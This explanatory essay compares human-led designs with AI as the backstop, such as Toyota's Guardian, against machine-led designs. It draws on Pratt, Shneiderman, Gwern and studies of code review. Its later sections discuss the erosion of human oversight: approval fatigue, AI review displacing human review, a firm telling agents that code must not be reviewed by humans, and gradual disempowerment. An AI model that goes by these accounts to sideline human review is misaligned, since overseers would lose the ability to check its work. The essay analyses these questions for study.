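# Whether keeping a human in charge with AI as the backstop still works once the AI is better at the job

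## What it means to keep the human in charge with AI as the backstop

A person and an AI system can share a task in two opposite ways, as they do in cars. In the first arrangement, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates while software monitors the road. If a crash is about to happen, the software briefly brakes or steers, then hands control back. In the second, the software drives while the person watches from behind the wheel, ready to take over if it makes a mistake. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI releases video showing first demonstration* presents a single test vehicle that ran both arrangements on a closed course with the same sensors and software. The first was called Guardian mode and the second Chauffeur mode.

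In a human-primary design such as Guardian, a person performs the task or makes the decision, and an AI warns, advises or intervenes. In a machine-primary design such as Chauffeur, the AI performs the task, and a person, if present, monitors, approves or takes over. The backstop is whichever party acts only when the one in charge is about to fail, so it is the software in Guardian and the person in a car that drives itself under supervision.

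*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems described as having a "human in the loop" really have an AI in the loop, because the human controls the process and the AI supports it. The paper contrasts a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but makes the choices itself, with a doctor who prescribes a drug and receives a caution from an AI. The doctor would keep working without the AI. The typical risks also differ between the two arrangements. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists misinterpretation and over-reliance by the human where the human decides, and wrong or biased actions by the AI where the AI decides.

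Whether a system is human-led or AI-led depends on where one draws the boundary of the task. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a safe gap, has handed over one part of driving and kept the rest. Natarajan and colleagues describe the two arrangements as nested. Checking a prescription for drug interactions may suit automation, for example, while the diagnosis around it stays with the doctor. They class driving in dense city traffic as human-led because, they argue, automation works best in well-defined settings. But machines can handle more settings as they improve, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already carries passengers through city traffic with no driver. Defining the arrangements by who performs the task avoids having to revise the definition with each improvement.

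### Levels 2 and 4

The standard vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the software continuously controls both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise throughout. The chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) describes people using these features as driving even when their feet are off the pedals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a particular district, a speed limit, certain hours or good weather. *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sums up Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

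Both levels are machine-primary. SAE still counts the person in a Level 2 car as the driver, because its levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what the person actually does. But the software does the moment-to-moment work and the person is the backstop, a job that people do poorly. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews research in which supervising drivers grew bored and distracted, trusted the automation too much, and took a long time to resume control in an emergency.

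SAE leaves automatic emergency braking off its automation scale because the system intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, while NHTSA puts it at Level 0. Toyota's Guardian is also hard to place. Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* quotes Ryan Eustice, then head of automated driving at the Toyota Research Institute, as saying that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition", since the levels concern relieving the driver of the task.

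An SAE level therefore doesn't measure how well the software drives. A Level 0 car could have software good enough to complete a whole trip but use it only in the instant before a crash. MotorBox's *Toyota sviluppa la guida autonoma di Livello 4*, citing Nikkei, reports that from 2028 Toyota intends to sell technology developed to Level 4 as "Level 2++", a label outside the SAE scale, with the driver still responsible.

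### Overriding, flagging and advising

Human-primary designs differ in how much the AI may do. It may override the person, changing the outcome whether or not they agree, as when a car brakes while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. It may flag something the person seems to have missed and leave the response to them. Or it may advise, giving a recommendation or a set of options before the person decides.

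Two medical examples from Natarajan and colleagues illustrate flagging and advising. In the first, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a patient's knee pain, and an AI flags the prescription for reconsideration because the patient has diabetes. The doctor may answer that the pain is acute and comes first, or may not have known about the diabetes and may change the prescription. In the second, an AI advises by generating candidate treatment plans, and the doctor selects one and tailors it. Flags and advice differ mostly in timing. A flag arrives after the person has formed a judgement, so a researcher can compare the judgement before and after it. Advice arrives earlier and shapes the judgement as it forms.

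An AI backstop can override a person, flag a problem or give advice, and results about one kind do not carry over to another because they can fail in different ways. An override fails when it acts needlessly or doesn't act when it should. A flag can also fail because the person ignores it, and advice can also fail because the person follows a bad recommendation or rejects a good one. Proof that automatic braking prevents crashes would be little evidence that doctors decide better after seeing an AI's diagnosis, because the car brakes without the driver's consent, while a diagnosis affects the patient only through the doctor's decisions.

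Many real systems combine more than one kind of backstop. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) proposes three roles for an AI in a car: an Advisor that only issues alerts, a Co-Pilot that nudges the steering or speed but yields to the driver at any time, and a Guardian that takes full control in life-threatening situations. The system would move from one role to the next as the danger grows or if the driver ignores its alerts.

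### How Toyota's Guardian works

Toyota's Guardian project is the most fully described attempt at an overriding design for cars. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt explained that Guardian uses basically the same perception and planning software as Chauffeur, but "only engages when needed". The driver keeps hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. If the software anticipates an accident, it alerts the driver with visual cues and alarms and, if necessary, briefly adjusts or takes over the speed and steering. Pratt described anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of this approach.

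Two years later the institute had developed a smoother way to intervene, which Pratt compared to the controls of a modern fighter jet in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019). When the pilot moves the stick, a flight-control system translates the pilot's intent into commands that keep the aircraft stable and inside a safe envelope, the range of states in which it remains controllable. A Guardian driver likewise feels fully in control most of the time, and the car nudges the driver back near the edge of the envelope. Toyota acknowledged in its press release that the problem is harder on the ground, because a car's envelope depends on its surroundings as well as its handling.

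The simplest form of such blending, which Wang and colleagues set out, is a weighted average:

u = λh + (1 − λ)c

Here h is the driver's command, c is the software's command, u is the command the car carries out, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The driver has full control at λ = 1, and the software has it at λ = 0. A controller can change λ from moment to moment. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) reports that blending the two commands has become the dominant method because it is more flexible than switching control wholly from one party to the other.

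Blending still requires an intervention rule, the condition under which the backstop overrides the one in charge. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, wrote out such a rule in work that Toyota's institute helped to fund. Their controller plans up to about nine seconds ahead and solves an optimisation problem, which in simplified form reads:

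minimise D + Q, while staying on the road and keeping the probability of collision below p

D measures how far the planned steering and acceleration depart from the driver's. Q measures the quality of the path, such as its smoothness and closeness to the middle of the lane. The controller has no forecast of the driver's next commands, so D carries nearly all the weight at the present instant and Q gains weight further ahead. The planned path must stay outside an ellipse around every other road user, and these ellipses grow as the prediction reaches further ahead. In one test the driver tried to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the controller held the car back.

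These tests took place in simulation, and the controller was given the positions of other vehicles and predictions of their movement, so its guarantee is only as good as those predictions. A very low p causes false interventions, in which the system stops turns that would have gone well. A higher p makes it intervene later and less often. *CARPAL* (2020) uses a more graded rule. The system estimates how well the driver's likely path and its own planned path would turn out, and how certain each estimate is. It takes over only when it has high confidence that the driver's path is bad and its own is good. In some less clear cases it issues a warning instead, which in one example avoided a needless takeover.

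Naser, Dorhout and colleagues (2017), in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, built this arrangement into a Toyota Prius, with a complete self-driving system running in the background. They argued that the car should be no less safe than with the driver alone, because a system that is unsure can always do nothing. This holds only if the software recognises when it is unsure, since a confident mistake produces a false intervention, and if the driver alone is still as capable as before the software arrived.

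Toyota's demonstrations show what Guardian can do when it acts. In one, a vehicle pulls out from behind a row of parked cars, too late for braking to help. Guardian alerts the driver, swerves into the next lane, which is clear only briefly, and swerves back before an obstruction ahead. Another demonstration recreated a three-car crash on a Californian motorway that a Toyota test car had recorded while a person was driving it. Engineers rebuilt the crash on a track with a soft dummy vehicle and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away. Toyota ran these trials itself on closed courses, and its engineers had studied the motorway crash in detail beforehand. The trials show which manoeuvres the system can perform, but not how often it would be right on a public road.

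Guardian can also stretch the idea of a backstop quite far. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a version that uses a camera to detect the state of the driver's eyes and brings the car to a safe halt if the driver falls asleep. In a demonstration, Guardian drove for an inattentive driver and later offered control back. During that time the machine is the primary driver, and the software needs most of the skills of a full driver. Toyota also proposed using Guardian to check other companies' self-driving systems, which would make one machine the backstop for another.

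### Three ways for an AI to outperform its operator

Whether it still makes sense to use an AI as a backstop depends on how the AI is better than the person. It may be better on average, making fewer errors over all the cases it handles. Pratt used this sense in a 2017 talk when he asked what level of safety the public would accept. Human drivers were then involved in about 35,000 road deaths a year in the United States, so a machine twice as safe would still leave 17,500. An average can also hide differences in the kinds of error, since the safer machine might cause some deaths that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

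An AI may instead be better in the worst cases, the rare and difficult situations where the most harm occurs. Being better on average does not guarantee this. In his 2019 talk, Pratt gave the example of a policeman signalling a car to stop at a green light. A person understands this at once, but he considered it a hard problem for machines at the time. Avinash Balachandran of Toyota's institute said at the MIT event that reaching 90 per cent capability is relatively easy and getting from there to 100 is very hard. A machine may also drive no better than a person on a quiet road but react far better in a skid.

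An AI may do things that its operator cannot do at all. Balachandran showed software keeping a car from sliding off a winding test track, and called this "much more outside what a regular driver could do".

How much a backstop helps depends on which of these senses of "better" applies. A backstop can most easily deliver an advantage in emergencies, because that is when it acts. An advantage spread thinly over ordinary driving mostly goes unused, because the software is idle then. If the AI can do something no human can, it can help by overriding the operator, but a flag or a recommendation is of little use to someone who can't carry it out in time. The operator also can't easily judge whether the AI was right to act.

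### The worries about the design

The most direct worry is that this arrangement wastes the AI's ability. If Guardian and Chauffeur share their software, a car in Guardian mode may be able to drive better than its owner, yet it uses that ability for only a few seconds at a time. If the software drove from the start, it might avoid each ordinary error that the intervention rule lets through.

Another worry is masking, in which good joint results hide a fall in the person's unaided performance. In a 2019 talk, Pratt described a slalom in which a driver using Guardian never clips a cone, whatever input the driver gives. A skilled driver and a careless one would both finish with a clean run, so someone would have to turn the software off to tell them apart. Natarajan and colleagues similarly consider ablation studies, which remove a component to measure what it contributes, essential for evaluating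 systems in which the human is in control.

Masking would matter less if the person's skill stayed the same, but it may decline. Deskilling, a fall in unaided performance caused by working with automation, threatens the second condition of Naser and colleagues' safety argument. A backstop that does nothing when unsure leaves the outcome to the driver, who may have become worse at handling such moments after years of reliable rescues. Still, a person who steers every mile gets far more practice than one who watches a screen, so the size of the effect needs to be measured.

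The last worry is competition, because a company that keeps the driver in a taxi must offer something worth the wage its driverless competitors save. Toyota's institute has not changed course. MOVEMNT's *Human centred AI and the importance of a user led autonomous approach* (2026) reports that Balachandran, speaking at the MOVE 2026 mobility event, presented AI assistance for drivers as an alternative to replacing them with robotaxis.

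## The case that the human can stay in charge however good the machine becomes

Toyota's institute has kept to the human-primary design partly because its head, Gill Pratt, rejects developers' usual argument for Level 4 driverless cars, which is that they would save lives. In IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, he called this "backwards thinking, even if you assume it'll be 10 times safer", because the software that would drive the car can also save lives by guarding a human driver.

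Pratt argues that, however good the machine becomes, there is no safety reason to take the wheel away from the driver, though he accepts that there is an economic case for Level 4 automation in taxis and trucks.

### Pratt's argument step by step

The argument starts from the software that Guardian and Chauffeur share. If engineers improve it so that it foresees a pedestrian stepping into the road half a second sooner, both a Chauffeur car and a Guardian car can brake half a second sooner. Progress in AI therefore isn't by itself a reason to remove the driver.

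Better AI driving makes a Guardian car safer mainly in emergencies, since the car would hardly use a better habit such as slowing earlier before a blind bend. How far Guardian falls behind Chauffeur depends on how much risk remains outside the moments when Guardian may act.

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch software that rarely fails, and people are bad at sustaining that kind of attention. In his 2017 speech for the Toyota Research Institute, Pratt traced the problem back to radar operators in the Second World War, who became less effective as their shifts wore on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in 1948 with a clock whose second hand occasionally jumped by two seconds instead of one. People missed more jumps the longer they watched.

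Better software can make this worse, because it gives the watcher fewer reasons to watch. In *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt gave Ackerman the extreme example of a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces a car every 100,000 miles would face one such moment in every two cars, after years of not being needed. The car also can't easily give enough warning. At 65 miles an hour it covers about 100 feet a second, so it would have to spot trouble some 1,500 feet ahead to give 15 seconds of notice. Guardian avoids the handover by having the person drive, and Pratt said that this "flipped the whole nature of who guards whom". His colleague Ryan Eustice argued in Mobility Engineering Technology that ordinary driving is stimulating enough to keep people engaged.

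Overtrust is a strong argument against Level 2, and against Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. It doesn't apply to Level 4, where the passenger never has to watch the road or take over. If a machine becomes good enough to need no watcher, overtrust is no longer a problem.

Pratt's case against Level 4 relies more on validation, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to release. Chauffeur has to cope with everything it meets, while Guardian, he told Ackerman, "needs to only handle the worst cases". If Guardian misses a danger, an alert and skilled driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, as in Naser and colleagues' safety argument. Testing a system that does all the driving is also slow because human drivers set a high standard. In *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025), an interview at an industry conference,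 Pratt said Americans drive 100 million miles between fatalities and called human driving "incredibly good".

But a backstop has to distinguish emergencies from ordinary driving, so it has to judge ordinary driving correctly too. Suppose a driver meets one real emergency in 100,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 12 million seconds of driving. If the software checks once a second and wrongly intervenes in one check per million, it makes 12 false interventions for each real emergency. Pratt is right that a missed emergency does less harm when a person is driving, but that doesn't make a backstop easy to validate.

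His remaining argument is about time. Pratt said in 2017 that Level 4 cars would take decades to become a significant part of the American fleet, and in his 2019 speech for the Toyota Research Institute he spoke of a "moral obligation" to use the technology sooner. A made-up example shows why this could matter. If a backstop protected 80 per cent of driving and prevented 30 per cent of the deaths there, it would prevent 24 per cent of all deaths. Driverless cars that prevented 90 per cent of deaths but did only 10 per cent of the driving would prevent 9 per cent. The backstop's advantage shrinks as driverless cars spread. It also depends on the backstop being cheap, and Pratt said in Gardner Web's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy* that cost was "the number-one issue", because buyers of private cars will pay for only so much extra equipment. A version with fewer sensors could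 reach more people but would lose some of the ability that makes Chauffeur good.

### High automation with high human control

Pratt's argument is mainly about cars. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues more generally that designers need not choose between automation and human control. Much of the field had assumed a trade-off between the two. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so each step up takes control away from the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces this scale with two, one for human control and one for automation, and argues that designers should often aim high on both. He criticises the SAE levels for building in the same trade-off.

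He illustrates this with pumps that give hospital patients pain relief. The simplest drips a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump chooses the dose from body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes. It gives the patient control with little automation. His preferred pump combines the trigger with software that works out a suitable dose for that patient and prevents an overdose, while a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

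Shneiderman doesn't recommend this combination everywhere. An airbag or a pacemaker must act faster than a person could, while people ride bicycles and play the piano for the sake of doing it themselves. He also warns against excess in either direction, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off. Two crashes killed 346 people.

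His examples show that automation and control can rise together, but "control" in them often means setting the goal. A photographer chooses the picture while the camera sets the focus and exposure. A lift passenger chooses the floor, and the machine does what a human operator used to do. Both are closer to machine-primary designs, so they support only the conclusion that people can keep a say over the result after they stop performing the task, which is weaker than Pratt's.

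Shneiderman comes closer to Pratt on cars. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he wants "safety-first cars" that build on collision avoidance and keep meaningful human control. But in his 2020 paper, he expects gradual improvements to eventually reduce the need for driver control, with regional centres managing traffic much as air-traffic controllers do.

### Reasons that do not depend on performance

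Responsibility is one reason to keep people in charge that would hold even if the machine were better at everything. A 2021 slide by Shneiderman reads "Only humans are liable, legally and morally". In his view, people who are responsible for a result must be able to foresee what their tools will do and to direct them. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, applies this to AI agents, which he regards as tools or "supertools" because only people have intentions. He proposes a chatbot screen that displays the available goals, styles and formats, so that users make more of the choices and see that the results are theirs. The researcher Chirag Shah replied that calling AI "just a tool" may understate the problem, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency, which obscures who is accountable.

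Some human must answer for the outcome, but that person need not be the driver. Pratt himself told Autocar that carmakers would inevitably have to take on all liability for accidents as cars reach Level 4.

Enjoyment is a more personal reason to let people drive. Pratt said in 2025 that safety and fun are separate dimensions and that a car can offer both. A car that can drift (corner in a controlled skid) could teach its owner to do it on a racetrack and use the same skill to avoid a crash on ice. Enjoyment is a good reason, though not everyone wants to drive or can. Toyota said in a December 2019 statement that Chauffeur was meant to help people who can't drive because of age or infirmity.

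Pratt also appeals to the value of work. Toyota began as a maker of looms, and at first each loom needed a person to watch for broken threads. The company then built looms that detected a break and raised a flag, so one person could mind many. Pratt concludes that automation should amplify human labour, not replace it. The example supports this less clearly than he suggests, since the loom did the weaving and each loom needed less human attention. Shneiderman's household example fits the point better. A robot could clear an older person's table, but Shneiderman would prefer that the person load a small dishwasher beside it, because this preserves their sense of being able to manage, however good the robot is.

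The last reason is that the public may refuse to accept deaths caused by machines. Pratt thinks people forgive human drivers because they can imagine making the same mistakes, but will expect machines to be perfect. He told IEEE Spectrum that a system only 10 per cent better than people would persuade statisticians and philosophers but not the general public. Speaking to Autocar, he compared driverless cars with vaccines, which people generally accept even though a few patients suffer serious complications.

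Public acceptance can change. Self Driving Cars 360's *Waymo's metric for 2026 success* reports that American regulators opened two investigations after incidents in school zones, including one in which a Waymo robotaxi struck a child at low speed. Waymo answered that the car had braked to six miles an hour and that a human driver could not have done as well. The company has continued to expand and counts over 270 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026). A backstop has the same problem, because if Guardian swerved needlessly and killed a cyclist, the public could blame a machine there too.

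### Bad plans and lapses of attention

A backstop leaves a person's bad plans in place until they become dangerous. Pratt concedes that Guardian can't prevent every crash, and gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic when another vehicle comes in from the side. A better driver might not have been in that position. Speeding, following too closely and setting out tired all create danger well before an emergency begins.

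One reply is to let the machine refuse some plans. Shneiderman points to ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, rail systems that limit a train's speed on curves, and aircraft that allow reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, also asks whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 miles an hour above the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but it would also slow a parent rushing an injured child to hospital, and he leaves the question open. Such limits recover part of the machine's advantage by taking decisions away from the driver, and enough of them would leave the driver in charge of little more than the destination.

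The other objection is that Pratt's reasoning about overtrust also applies to Guardian. A driver whom Guardian has rescued many times may assume it always will, and start looking at a phone. Smooth intervention could encourage this, because blended control, as Gardner Web describes it, makes drivers feel far more skilled than they are.

Eustice answers that steering keeps people engaged. Pratt also suggested giving drivers a mild second task, such as conversation with a software agent, because long-haul truckers who talk on two-way radios have comparatively good safety records. He acknowledged that experts disagree about such tasks and that his institute had only begun to study them. A stronger reply is that a lapse does less harm in Guardian, because the software still monitors the road when the driver stops watching, whereas a Level 2 car relies on the driver as its backstop.

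That reply is persuasive only if the software reliably catches what the driver misses, and software that does so leaves the driver contributing less. Mackworth's result can't show how much a driver's attention would fall, because his subjects watched a clock and did not steer anything. Shneiderman lists vigilance and the loss of skill among the difficult remaining questions.

### What would change their minds

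Pratt wants proof that the technology is far better than the best human driver before taxis and trucks go driverless. Testing his safety argument requires a different comparison, between driverless cars and human drivers guarded by the same software on the same roads. Waymo's claims do not provide that comparison. In Toyota's (2026) announcement of its plan to build cars for Waymo's driverless service, a Waymo executive says its cars are up to 20 times safer than human drivers for serious crash injuries, but this is the company's own figure and the comparison is with human drivers in general. If driverless cars remained much safer than guarded drivers, that would show that most of the software's advantage is lost when it serves only as a backstop. Evidence that Guardian drivers look away as often as Level 2 drivers would remove much of the argument based on driver attention.

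One of Pratt's premises has already weakened. In 2017 he told Ackerman that people were very good at predicting what others on the road would do and that machines were particularly bad at it. By 2025 he said that automation was starting to learn this. Each such advance weakens the argument from complementary skills but not the argument from shared software.

Shneiderman allows control to shift to devices as they prove reliable. Early automatic gearboxes were poor, but later ones generally outperformed people, and drivers accepted them while keeping a way to take over on steep hills and icy roads. He still thinks emergency vehicles need full human control, partly because a driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. Driverless cars that reliably followed such signals would weaken that example. But no safety record could settle his argument about responsibility, which is about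 who should answer for an outcome, not who is more likely to produce a good one.

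## The case that human control of the task is a passing stage

Shneiderman accepts that control may shift to a device once it has proved reliable. People who regard human control as a passing stage expect the same to happen with most tasks. They think that each improvement in an AI increases what is lost by keeping a person in charge, until hardly anyone is willing to do so.

### A check on errors cannot supply a better plan

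Suppose every plan for a task could be scored from 0 to 100. The person's plan scores 70 and the AI's would score 90, but the AI can intervene only when the person's plan scores below 40, so the result is 70. If the AI improves until its plan would score 99, the result is still 70. The better AI may recognise plans below 40 more reliably, but the person's ability still limits how good the result can be.

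Human control has already been a passing stage in "advanced chess", where each player works with a chess program. The essayist Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. This kept the human in charge with the AI as a backstop, but a blunder check could not suggest stronger moves that the grandmaster had never considered. By the early 2000s, players were letting the program propose moves and choosing among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing opening moves.

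This objection matters less in driving, where most of the value lies in arriving without a crash and a better route adds little. It matters most in work such as science, where the aim is to discover something new. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes assistants that work under close human direction from "AI Scientists" that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their ideas. An early example, the robot Adam, chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes. A researcher who used such a machine only to catch mistakes would lose most of what it could do. King still thinks people are better at judging which questions are important, and warns that these systems could "automate error".

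A human-primary design can also let the AI suggest a better plan, but the result then depends on whether the person recognises that it is better. Some evidence also suggests that an AI's advantage is largest where the person has gone wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of its Claude models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. The best model proposed a better next step than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. That pattern suits a backstop. But Anthropic used another Claude model as the judge and picked the moments with hindsight, whereas a backstop has to tell good moves from bad ones as they happen.

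### The human step sets the pace

Even a person who contributes good judgement takes time. Suppose a human step takes up a share s of the time a job used to need, and AI makes the rest of the job k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k of its former time, so:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If the human step takes a tenth of the original time and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole job goes about 9 times faster. If AI does the rest 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 9.9. It can never pass 10, because the human step still takes a tenth of the original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. In its example, writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the process, so an AI that writes them 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

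A competitor that also hands the human step to the AI would be 100 times faster than before, or about 11 times faster than the company that kept its person. With k at 1,000, it would be about 100 times faster than that company. Although the person works as fast as before, keeping them puts the company further behind as the AI gets faster. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

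A person with a share of 0.1 mainly approves the AI's work. In a human-primary design the person does most of the work, which limits the speedup much more. If the person's part takes 90 per cent of the time, even an infinitely fast AI speeds up the job by only 11 per cent.

Software companies already face this problem. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that human review has become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The share of proposed code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger proportion of changes than before, although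 reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed. Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software firm StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

However, a faster worker can't always finish a job sooner. A driverless car has to obey the same speed limits and sit in the same traffic as any other, so k is close to 1 for the length of a journey, though removing the driver saves a wage and frees the driver's time. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that clinical trials would still take years if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds. The formula also assumes that each step must follow the one before it. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that steps often overlap in real work, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must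 be done in order.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI makes up poorly for a shortage of people. This could be a reason to automate the remaining human steps, but the study also found more new apps without a rise in total app usage, and removing reviewers would not create more users.

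A slower process can also be worthwhile if it succeeds more often. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that a slight delay is acceptable in many complex tasks, and that an AI should do routine parts alone and consult people only at critical points. But the paper expects the best level of human involvement to fall as AI improves, which concedes much of the case against human-primary designs.

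Liang gives a reason to expect people to stay involved for longer. He models a task as a series of decisions, some of them "novel", meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. Someone has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes, so human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task. Small error rates also add up, so an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. A better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but the total stops growing with the task only if every kind of human input falls to zero. Liang calls this sharp break his model's prediction "most likely to be wrong", because an AI that learned during a task could need less and less help. Even if his model is right, people's lasting role in it is to specify and check work that the AI carries out, which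 is a machine-primary design.

### Why systems that act displace systems that advise

Gwern's essay responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tools". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined a tool as a system that works out the best action and shows it to the user, and an agent as one that also carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests routes but doesn't drive the car. By this definition, an AI that only flags problems or gives advice is a tool. Guardian is an agent, though it acts for only a few seconds at a time.

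Gwern argues partly on commercial grounds. Customers want results, just as a traveller would rather be at the destination than receive excellent directions to it. A product that delivers the result therefore has an advantage over one that helps the customer achieve it, and wherever companies or armies compete, some will choose the first. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Demirer and colleagues' results fit this account. Coding activity rose 40 per cent with tools that suggest the next lines of code, 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But releases rose much less, which shows that speeding up one step doesn't bring an equal gain in the finished product.

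The other part is technical. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so Gwern reasons that it can match any tool and do better wherever acting helps. This assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

Acting also gives a system better data to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, began by learning to predict moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength. Recordings of random movements contain almost no successful grips, so a robot arm learning to grip has to try movements itself and build on the ones that come close. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain little about what to do after one, which is when a backstop in a car has to act.

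But the technical argument shows only that engineers should let a system act while it learns. They can let it drive millions of simulated miles, crashes included, and then install it in a car that a person drives. Guardian and Chauffeur already share their software, so the argument helps explain how to build a good backstop but doesn't settle who should be in charge.

The commercial argument against human-primary designs is stronger, though Gwern says that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Even so, he says, "the pressure will always be there". High-frequency trading shows both this pressure and the risk of removing people. Gwern says a trading firm can't keep many people in its decision loop and stay profitable. He says this helps explain Knight Capital's heavy losses, because when a program goes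 wrong, people may not understand the fault in time to stop it.

### How people could lose control without choosing to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from products to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of American GDP. Governments need workers' taxes, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did this work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people.

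Humans could lose control of the task through many small decisions that each make sense. A company that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals. It also pays for training, payroll taxes and workplace safety, while a rival can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. As a result, it loses business to companies that give AI more control. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which leaves fewer capable people to put in charge. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked.

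Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the same thing can happen within one person's work. Developers judge AI agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", and its user, who still has the authority to refuse, starts to approve requests without reading them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for this drift in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of code changes that another person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very active developers may explain much of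 it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for people to notice what is happening and use the law to stop it, because companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying. Welfare payments funded by taxing AI would help displaced workers, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such accounts include only feedback loops that reinforce the trend. Historically, people have also resisted technologies, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, people who expect to lose their influence to AI could organise early to resist it. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit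 and colleagues give reasons why it might not.

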